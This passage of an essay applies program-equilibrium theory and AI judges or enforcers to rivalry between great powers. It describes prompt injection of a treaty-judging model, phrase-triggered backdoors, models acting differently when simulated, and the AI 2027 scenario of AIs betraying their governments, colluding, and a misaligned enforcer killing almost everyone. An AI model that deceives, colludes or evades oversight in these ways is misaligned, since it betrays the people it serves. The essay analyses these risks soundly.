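Programs that read code make such conditions possible. The simplest one cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both states submit it, each gets 3. If one state submits anything else, the other's program defects against it and it gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Tennenholtz called such a stable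 pair of programs a program equilibrium.

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Engineers working separately for rival governments would be unlikely to write identical programs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced matching code with proof. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this proof exists when two such programs meet, even though each program's proof seems to depend on the other's. Caspar Oesterheld described an easier version in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). That program cooperates if it can prove that if it cooperates,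 its opponent will too. When the opponent is a copy, both halves of that statement describe the same behaviour, so the proof is simple, and extra spaces in the copy's code don't affect it.

### Copying a simulated opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy its move. But if both programs did this, each would simulate the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability e without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

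Suppose the United States and China both submit this program, with e set at 0.1. The American program has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it simulates the Chinese program, which also has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the American program. On average, it takes nine simulations to reach a program that cooperates immediately. The program simulating it copies that choice, as does each program before it, so both states always cooperate.

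A state that submits a program that always defects gets 5 if its opponent cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e

Cooperating would have given it 3, so defection fails when e is below one half. With e at 0.1, the defector expects only 1.4.

The limit on e depends on how much a state can gain by cheating. If racing against a trusting rival pays T instead of 5, e must be below 2/(T − 1). If AI raises T to 201, e must be below 1 percent, and each decision takes about 100 simulations. A larger T therefore requires more computing time, whereas escrow would require a larger deposit. But the states would have to choose e before they knew how large T would become.

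Oesterheld's later note shows that his program also cooperates with the proof-seeking ones, so two states would not have to agree on a single design. But adding a third state can create what *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls a "hydra of simulations". If each program has to simulate two others and e is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number grows without limit.

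### Secrets that block a deal

In these games, both sides know what every outcome is worth to each side. Fearon's other explanation for war was private information, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended the theory to cover it.

In one example, a country proposes how to divide a territory, and a second country accepts or fights. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The second country could avoid this by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 10 by attacking the right place and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. Guessing would lose it 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. Once inspectors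 have found the weak point, an attack would gain it 10. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and fight a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

With conditional disclosure, the second country's program reveals that country's secrets only if the first country's program is bound to offer the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. If the first country submits any other program, it learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones that ordinary inspections cannot always achieve. The programs can achieve them because no country has to reveal a secret before the other side is bound.

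They also built a working version from Oesterheld's program. The programs share a source of random numbers, so they all stop simulating at the same point, even with three or more players. A cheater can still gain a little, because the programs sometimes cooperate without checking. If e is 1 percent, it can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

A rival that reads a program may find the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both sides' agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out information that the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its own contents. This might let two states compare military strength without revealing where their submarines are, but both would have to trust the box, just as they would the enclosure around a treaty-enforcing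 chip.

### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to put the theory into practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

Language models are much better at reading programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, as Oesterheld's does.

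The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, and could see their opponent's previous code before each revision. Some were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could end up dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder coin-collecting game, the purely self-interested type took over.

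This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may seem, because each program played ten rounds against its opponent and could retaliate in later rounds. The programs also relied less on reading each other's code after the first stage, as the agents learned from earlier results.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player could split a sum of money equally with another or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the seven that set conditions all scored higher than "always share" and "always take". The winner shared only with players that would share with it. But a government could publish one strategy and follow another, which no player could do here because Claude applied each strategy as written.

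Full transparency may not be necessary. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave simple programs only partial information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. As the programs received more information, more cooperation became stable. A state that revealed only part of its AI's design might therefore gain some trust, although these programs were far simpler than a neural network.

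Without such a mechanism, today's models behave much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four single-round dilemmas, and all six defected throughout. The two remedies that worked best were contracts that made players pay each other depending on what they did, and mediators that chose for the players who delegated to them. In both cases the experiment guaranteed that the deal took effect, a guarantee that rival states don't have.

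### Why states are harder to read than programs

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes several ways advanced AI systems might make believable commitments. They could have transparent designs, delegate decisions to agents with different goals, or install simple automatic devices. They could also rely on a powerful arbitrator, a network of trusted partners, or the prospect of punishment in later dealings. Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

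Program equilibrium assumes **transparent designs**. A short program contains a readable rule for when to cooperate, but a neural network's weights do not. Leskelä compares the problem to biology, where researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm but still cannot explain most of how they work. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible.

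Simulation is more promising, since a rival can run a model without understanding it. But the rival would need the model's weights, so the leading state would have to give away its AI or put it in something like DiGiovanni and Clifton's box. The rival would also have to recreate the situation in which the model would decide, including any secret orders and intelligence. And a model that recognised the simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this by hiding from each program whether it is in a simulation, which would be much harder with an AI that knew a lot about the world.

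Leskelä suggests that very capable AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read. Commitment would then be weak at first and stronger later, but a declining state needs a reliable promise before its rival pulls ahead.

**Delegation** is a different problem, because a player in the game always does what the program chooses, while a government could bypass its AI. It could use people or hidden systems to get around a readable AI, just as it could with a treaty-following one. A proof about one model also would not cover its successors.

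Oesterheld told Filan that governments are already partly readable because they have constitutions, laws and declared policies. The dispute over the Iran war shows how little these documents can reveal. Anyone could read the American rules on war powers, but Congress and the White House disagreed about what they required.

Automatic devices avoid much of this uncertainty because they are simple. Leskelä's example is a Soviet system that could reportedly launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. A device that fires if a bomb goes off is much easier for a rival to understand than a neural network. But such a device could not interpret a promise like "we will share computing power except in an emergency", and a faulty sensor could start a war.

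**Trusted partners** could pass promises between states that cannot read each other's systems. Suppose a third country can judge American promises because its AI is similar to America's, and China trusts that country because the two have a long history. The United States could then make promises to China through that country. If each of the two links were 90 percent reliable and they failed independently, the chain would be 81 percent reliable. A single arbitrator would shorten the chain, but both rivals would have to trust it.

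Leskelä warns that the threat of later punishment gives little assurance when the stakes keep rising. An agent that intends to cheat once will keep its small promises until the prize is large enough. A rival can therefore learn little from ten years of honest trade about how a state would use a decisive advantage.

### Threats and the rush to commit

A state that can bind itself to a promise may also be able to bind itself to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. AI-controlled weapons could similarly make coercion more common if a state could tie their use to a detailed list of demands. The threat may be believable only if no human can stop it, which gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision. Removing them would make a false alarm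 much more dangerous.

Leskelä thinks complex commitments may favour cooperation over extortion. To believe a complicated threat, the victim would have to help verify it and could refuse, whereas a trading partner wants to know that a promise is genuine. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they suit destructive threats but cannot represent a detailed agreement. Since states can already build these devices but cannot yet build readable AI, they may be able to make believable threats before they can make believable promises.

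Surrogate goals might make threats less harmful. As *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains, an agent can treat a threat against something else as seriously as a threat against what its owner values. For example, a state's AI might respond to a threat against an empty data centre as if the centre were in use. If the threatener carried out its threat, it would destroy only the empty building. But the threatener has to believe that the agent has this goal, so the method itself needs a credible commitment.

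Even without threats of violence, binding programs can produce very unequal deals. Suppose the American program cooperates 60 percent of the time if China's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. China expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from accepting, and the United States expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. China would get only 1 by refusing, so it accepts. Accepting would remain China's better choice as long as the American program cooperated more than a third of the time.

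Each state therefore has a reason to commit first and leave its rival to adapt. It might commit before it understands its own AI or knows what its rival could accept. If both states committed to the 60 percent demand before reading each other's programs, both programs would defect and each state would get 1. In a real crisis, incompatible commitments could lead to war. A state might even refuse to read its rival's program, so that a demand written there could not influence its own choice.

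DiGiovanni and Clifton say developers would need to either agree on acceptable outcomes in advance or build programs flexible enough to settle on one of several fair divisions. Flexibility makes deadlock less likely, but a rival that knows how flexible a program is can demand the worst division the program will accept.

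## An AI judge that both sides trust

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's AI systems could let a third system inspect both. They would jointly approve an AI model, seal it inside a computer and give it secrets that neither would show the other. The model would decide whether either side had broken their treaty and report only its verdict. The computer would then erase everything else.

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI might end conflicts between rising and declining powers, argues that rival states lack an enforcer that can both punish a breach and safely receive private information. A human arbitrator would be a citizen of some country and would remember the secrets afterwards, whereas a computer can run an AI model without keeping any trace of what the model has read.

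An AI judge might also settle questions that evidence from chips cannot. Suppose the United States and China agree not to develop cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. An AI that read a laboratory's plans, messages and code might be able to tell whether the laboratory was looking for software flaws in order to exploit them or to fix them.

### One case from start to finish

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system could work. Its closest example is a regulator that wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data, without learning the company's business secrets. The paper does not discuss treaties, but a treaty could use the same steps.

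Suppose China suspects that an American laboratory is breaking the ban on cyberattacks. The two governments have already agreed on the model that will act as judge, the records it will receive and the exact wording of the question. They have also agreed that it may answer only "yes" or "no". The question might be whether the records show work on an attack against the other side's nuclear command systems.

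Both governments then check and seal the computer. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into its own chip, which inspectors could X-ray and compare with the blueprints. The computer would sit in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and its memory would lose its contents without power.

The United States loads the laboratory's records in encrypted form, and the computer decrypts them inside the cage. The model can read the records but cannot change them or look anything up elsewhere. A separate device checks that the model's output is one of the two permitted words, and both governments see the answer. They then cut the power, which clears the memory. The model's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing from the case.

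A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one location from about a million. A state could search for a submarine by asking whether it was in the northern half of the Pacific, then halving the area with each further question. The treaty would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their wording. Shumailov and colleagues also consider giving the system some discretion over which questions to answer, though each government might suspect it of protecting the other.

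### A green light for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector can use radiation to check that an object is a real warhead, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements, compares them with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such a system. It would have checked whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was suitable for weapons and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They never put it into regular use.

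The warhead's owner must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the owner has not rigged the green light. To address both concerns, they can build several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle. The owner keeps the device that measured the warhead, because it might still contain secrets. States could do the same with the computers that ran an AI judge.

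Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, researchers who worked together at Princeton, reduced the problem further by building an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers could not have planned to rig a warhead inspection decades later. It also has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can check it thoroughly.

An AI judge would run on chips with billions of transistors, using a model whose weights nobody can read as a set of rules. It would also have to interpret evidence, whereas a warhead detector compares a few measurements with fixed limits. Nuclear inspection therefore offers good methods for sealing and checking the computer, but no method for showing that the model is fair. The slow progress of information barriers is also discouraging, since states have hesitated to rely even on these much simpler machines.

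### Sealed hardware or cryptography

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust a sealed computer. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. They can do this by exchanging encrypted messages, using a method that is provably secure if certain mathematical problems are hard.

Such methods work best on questions that can be stated as exact calculations, and "Is this laboratory preparing an attack?" is hard to state that way. Running a whole language model on encrypted data is possible but extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word), even with a model that was tiny by current standards. At that speed, a judge that reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering would take about 35 days.

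Shumailov and colleagues therefore accept a weaker guarantee. Their approach relies on a capable model and a secure computer, and they acknowledge that nobody could fully prove it correct, partly because human language is imprecise.

Duddu and He built a working version using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps data private during processing. They gave three small models confidential material and attacked them with questions designed to extract it. In two kinds of task, the unprotected models leaked secrets in 49 to 100 percent of attacks. The researchers then trained the models to resist and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary, which reduced leaks to between 1 and 4 percent. In the first task, an answer that needed no rewriting took about 11 seconds, and a rewritten one took about 40.

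A leak rate of 1 percent would still be too high if a rival could attack repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a rival that made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A treaty judge that answered only "yes" or "no" would avoid most of this danger because it could not repeat a secret. But it also could not explain its verdict, and a state that lost a case would want an explanation.

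Information can also escape through the computer's behaviour, such as how long a task takes or how much power it uses. An observer who saw which files the judge opened might learn which facility was under suspicion. In one of Duddu and He's designs, the model reads every record in the same order for every question, so the sequence reveals nothing. They leave other leaks of this kind to future work. They also assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, which China would have little reason to do if the chip were American.

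When Shumailov and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 also could not guarantee that data in the chip's memory stayed confidential or was erased afterwards, so operators would have had to isolate the machine and switch it off between cases.

### Agreements that delete themselves

Rivals could use the same equipment to negotiate. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) begins with an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it. Once a buyer has heard the description, they no longer need to pay. The paper's example is John Harrison, an English clockmaker who showed officials how to find longitude at sea and then waited decades for his full reward.

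In their proposal, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the buyer gets the idea and the inventor gets the money; otherwise, the computer deletes everything. Two states could use this method for military secrets, much like DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box.

Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that someone might break into the hardware. They suggest dividing the secret among devices from several providers, so that thieves would need k of them to cooperate. Suppose each break-in has an independent chance p of detection, and that each provider loses C if anyone detects the theft. The theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

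kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one half, a single device protects a secret worth up to C, and three devices protect one worth up to 21C. This is encouraging for an invention, but the locations of a country's nuclear submarines could be worth far more than any penalty a chip company could pay. A provider that stole them on its government's orders might also expect that government to protect it rather than punish it. If the government had gained a decisive advantage, C could fall close to zero, and the system could then protect only secrets of very little value.

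The agents would also have to recognise when it was safe to speak. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 trials and scored how much of the invention they revealed, from 0 to 1:

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not secure | 0.30 |
| They were secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
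| They were secure, and a technical check confirmed it | 0.47 |
| They were supposedly secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more cautious. A successful check made seven more open but three less open, and two of those three disclosed about 71 percent less. In an earlier trial with the strategy game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate in secret formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that could not. If a state let such an agent choose what to tell the judge, the agent might therefore withhold evidence that would have cleared the state. The treaty could avoid this by specifying which records the state must load.

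### How AI compares with human judges

The best-known experiment on AI as a judge concerns international law. In the original version, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges a simulated war-crimes appeal based on a case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic.

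Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which the judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, yet their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students followed the law and ignored sympathy.

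Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. The model followed precedent in more than 90 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for the students, according to Tech.co's news report *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*. The researchers tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

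In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran suggest that experienced judges depart from the rules for good reasons. They doubt that strict rule-following is better in many cases, but a treaty between rivals may be one where it is. Each state would want to know in advance what the judge would count as a breach, and neither would want the verdict to depend on which country seemed more sympathetic. But strict rule-following could also reward a state that defeated the treaty's purpose without violating its wording.

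Human judges from both countries would not necessarily follow legal rules either. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States and China, and again found no effect of precedent.

More recent research also finds AI more consistent than people. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described an experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In a study of criminal sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves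 did. The sentencing result is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly even if the average was too harsh.

In most of these experiments, the judge received the relevant facts in a manageable file. A treaty judge would have to find them in an enormous set of technical records, some of which a state might have prepared to mislead it. The judge should probably leave exact calculations to ordinary software. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a mathematical colouring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time, but it was better at writing programs to check them. Today's models are far stronger, but a short program is still easier for two rivals to inspect than a model's judgement.

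### AI arbitration in business

Companies can already have an AI system draft a decision in a real dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division released an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases that rely only on written evidence (AAA-ICDR (2025)). Both sides must agree to use it. Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) calls this the first time a major arbitration institution has used AI to generate awards.

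The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. It evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final (Bloomberg Law, *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool*, 2025).

A treaty judge would have none of these advantages. It would have no past rulings on AI treaties to learn from, and a human reviewer would have to see the secrets that the sealed computer was supposed to protect. The construction companies can also ask a court to enforce the award or set it aside. Their use of AI shows that parties will accept its help in a routine dispute, but it is weak evidence that a government would accept its verdict on a matter of national survival.

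### How often an accusation would be wrong

Even an accurate judge could make many false accusations if breaches were rare. Suppose a state breaks the treaty in 5 percent of years. The judge catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly reports one in 2 percent of clean years. In 1,000 such years, the state would break the treaty in 50, and the judge would report 45 of them. It would also report a breach in 19 of the 950 clean years. The share of its reports that were correct would be

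45 / (45 + 19) ≈ 70%

If every report of cheating led to sanctions, nearly a third of the sanctions would punish a state that had kept its promise. Only 5 of the 936 reports of compliance would be wrong. On these figures, the judge would be better at reassuring a suspicious rival than at proving that a state had cheated.

An honest state would have a 33 percent chance of being falsely reported at least once in 20 years, so it would want modest penalties. But the penalty must be large enough to deter cheating. In the two-year example, the rising state gains 20 by breaking the smallest promise that keeps the peace. Cheating raises its chance of punishment from 2 to 90 percent, so a penalty of about 23 is enough to deter it. An honest state would then lose less than 0.5 a year on average to false reports. If AI raises the gain from cheating to 200, the penalty must be about 227, and an honest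 state would lose more than twice the original annual prize of 100 from a single false report.

Other designs change the reliability of the reports considerably:

| Breaches occur in | Judging | Breaches caught | Clean years with a false report | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of years | One judge | 90% | 2% | 70% |
| 1% of years | One judge | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 5% of years | One judge that demands stronger evidence | 70% | 0.5% | 88% |
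| 5% of years | Two judges must agree, and they share half of their false reports | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| 5% of years | Two judges must agree, and their errors are independent | 81% | 0.04% | 99% |

The second row shows that if the treaty deters most cheating, a larger share of the remaining reports will be false. The last two rows show why a second judge should differ from the first as much as possible. Two copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

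Sanctions could therefore come in stages. After the first report, the other side might pause deliveries of chips or money, which it could easily resume. It would impose lasting penalties only after a different model had confirmed the breach. Waiting for confirmation would give a cheater some extra time, but a second AI review could take hours or days, whereas a human tribunal might take years.

These calculations treat the judge's accuracy as fixed. A state that planned to cheat would look for the kinds of breach the judge was worst at detecting, so the real detection rate could be much lower than the rate in tests.

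### Who trains the judge

Neither side would accept a judge that its rival had trained alone. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that advanced AI systems could train a successor together and that the rivals could hold the weights in joint custody. Both governments would approve the training data and methods, watch the training, and keep a fingerprint of the finished model so they could detect any later changes.

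Joint training would not rule out sabotage. An American engineer might add a few training documents that teach the model to overlook American breaches whenever a file contains a particular phrase. The model would behave fairly in every test without that phrase. The essay acknowledges this danger, and also that inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave.

Auditors can sometimes find such hidden loyalties. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, and four teams tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that rivals would need to see how the judge was trained as well as the finished model.

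Other results are less reassuring. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that ordinary safety training could fail to remove a planted behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. In 2022, cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions, a developer could plant a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning would reveal. An intelligence agency would also try harder to hide a loyalty than researchers designing an exercise for auditors. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors, but for rival states that check may be the hardest part of the plan.

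Some forms of bias would be easier to find. The two governments could swap the words "United States" and "China" in thousands of test cases and see whether the verdicts changed. This would reveal a general preference for one country, but not a bias triggered only by a secret phrase.

Each state could instead supply its own judge. If both judges had to agree before either reported a breach, each state could protect itself by supplying a judge that never found it guilty. If either judge could report a breach alone, each state could use its own to accuse the other whenever it liked. A third judge could break the tie, but the two states would then have to agree on who trained it.

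*Freeing Thucydides* argues that the parties do not need perfect verification, only enough to make the deal better than the alternative. That holds if the judge's errors are random, but a hidden loyalty is more dangerous than its average effect suggests. If China saw a 5 percent chance that the judge would never report an American breach, its estimate of the detection rate would fall only from 90 to 85.5 percent. But the United States would know whether it had planted the loyalty, and if it had, it could cheat knowing that the judge would not report it.

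### Evidence meant to mislead

A perfectly loyal judge could still reach the wrong verdict if a state gave it false or incomplete evidence. The easiest way to deceive it would be to leave out the records of a secret laboratory, so inspectors would still have to search for undeclared sites.

A state could make later forgery harder by giving its rival a digital fingerprint of each day's encrypted records. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the state later changed a document, the records would no longer match the fingerprint. The state could still write false records in the first place. To help detect this, the judge could compare different kinds of evidence, such as staff messages, purchases and computer logs, because it is harder to invent several sets of records that agree.

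The accused state might also hide instructions in its documents, such as a sentence telling the judge to answer "no". Less obvious changes, such as strings of characters that mean nothing to a person, can also affect a model. Shumailov and colleagues warn that publishing the model would help attackers, who could test inputs on their own copies until one worked.

Each government would want to study the AI judge closely before accepting its verdicts, but a government that kept a copy could use it to practice deceiving the judge. To reduce this risk, the two sides could allow tests only on machines under joint control. They could also approve several different models and choose one at random after the evidence was sealed, so that a cheater would have to deceive all of them to be sure of success.

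### Appealing against a verdict

A state that lost would probably demand an appeal, but the computer would have erased the evidence and the judge's reasoning. To make an appeal possible, the accused state could keep its own encrypted copy of the records. An appeal judge would check this copy against the original fingerprint, then re-examine the case in another sealed computer. If both sides had submitted secrets, both would have to submit them again. A state happy with the first verdict might refuse, so the treaty would need to penalise refusal.

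The appeal judge could reach a new verdict, but neither government could read the reasons for the old one. Even if the first judge had released its reasons, they might not have been the real ones. The University of Chicago Law School reports that this is one of Posner's main objections to AI judges. The objection also applies to human judges, since the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment did not mention the defendant's character either. But lawyers have long experience of challenging human judges, and far less of showing that a model has made a mistake.

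Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious errors. A treaty with an AI judge would instead have to allow reliance on AI and specify when people could overrule it. The AI would only be an adviser if either government could reject its verdicts, but if neither could, an undetected flaw might determine the outcome of case after case.

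### Verdicts that a state can ignore

A correct verdict does not force anyone to obey it. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply. In 2016, an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the decision void. Both governments knew what the judges had decided, so a more accurate or more secretive judge would not have changed the result.

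A trusted verdict could still make a state more likely to be punished for a breach. Other countries often disagree about whether a state has cheated, which gives them an excuse not to impose sanctions. If they had approved the judge in advance, they would find it harder to deny the breach. The holder of assets in escrow could also agree to release them to the injured side once two different models had confirmed the breach. An AI judge would make these penalties more accurate without making them larger.

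The judge also could not prevent a power shift from weakening the penalties. A state that no longer feared them could stop giving the judge records. Its rival would then know that the treaty had failed, but it would have enough time to respond only if the warning came early. Some proposals therefore give an AI the means to enforce its own decisions, including weapons.

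## An AI enforcer that holds the weapons

The United States could ignore the ruling on Nicaragua, and China could ignore the ruling on the South China Sea, because no court had the power to force them to comply. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes giving an AI that power. Rival states would jointly build the AI, agree on the rules it must follow, and hand it their weapons and other means of physical coercion. The essay's title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising state threatens to overtake a dominant one. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end this danger.

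Courts and police enforce promises between citizens, and separate governments have occasionally created a similar enforcer over themselves. The American states gave control of military force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union accepted common rules. But great powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. The essay argues that an AI could offer a strong guarantee that it will follow a particular set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can.

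An AI enforcer that holds the weapons is, in principle, the strongest answer to the power shift problem. A deposit in escrow has to grow with the gain from cheating, but the enforcer can stop a state from cheating however much the state would gain. It only has to remain stronger than any state that might challenge it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a similar enforcer in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They suggested that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems whose goal was to uphold it, and give those systems military capabilities. This might solve commitment problems, because the systems would keep enforcing the compromise even after one group had a reason to abandon it. They thought such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up.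 They were describing what AGI would make feasible, and did not predict that anyone would do it.

Shulman has discussed parts of the idea in interviews. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems could be more transparent than people, so governments could let one another verify how a system worked. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he pointed out that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, who may refuse to defend an unpopular government. If developers could choose an AI's real motives as easily as they now change its behaviour, whoever built AI security forces would decide what they were loyal to. Shulman raised this largely as a danger, but building a neutral enforcer would require the same ability to choose an AI's motives.

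### A treaty between two AI systems

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a version of such a treaty. The project presents the scenario as a forecast rather than a recommendation. In both of its endings, the United States and China replace their most advanced AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1.

In one ending, an American company slows down and makes its AI trustworthy, while China's best AI secretly cares nothing for China. The Chinese AI contacts the American one and offers to betray its government. They agree that the American AI will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. Neither trusts the other, so they design Consensus-1 to enforce their treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only AI that abides by the treaty.

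Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important ones, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack its rival would first have to win a civil war against its own AI systems.

The two governments sign a public version of the treaty that seems to give each nearly everything it wants. The public version is a decoy, although the White House knows about the real one. Around 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party, and most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

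In the other ending, the AI systems of both countries are misaligned. They promise that Consensus-1 will want both countries to flourish, but they build it to serve their own goals, and it later kills almost everyone. The enforcement works in both endings, but the disasters happen because at least one government does not know what Consensus-1 is enforcing.

### Why both states should prefer a deal

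Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, the weaker has a 40 percent chance, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The stronger state expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and the weaker expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they instead held a lottery for the whole prize with the same odds, the stronger would expect 0.60 and the weaker 0.40.

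They could get the same result by dividing the prize 60–40, but some prizes are hard to divide. For example, each state might want its own political system to govern the world. *Freeing Thucydides* uses the lottery to argue that states can make a deal even when their goals are completely incompatible.

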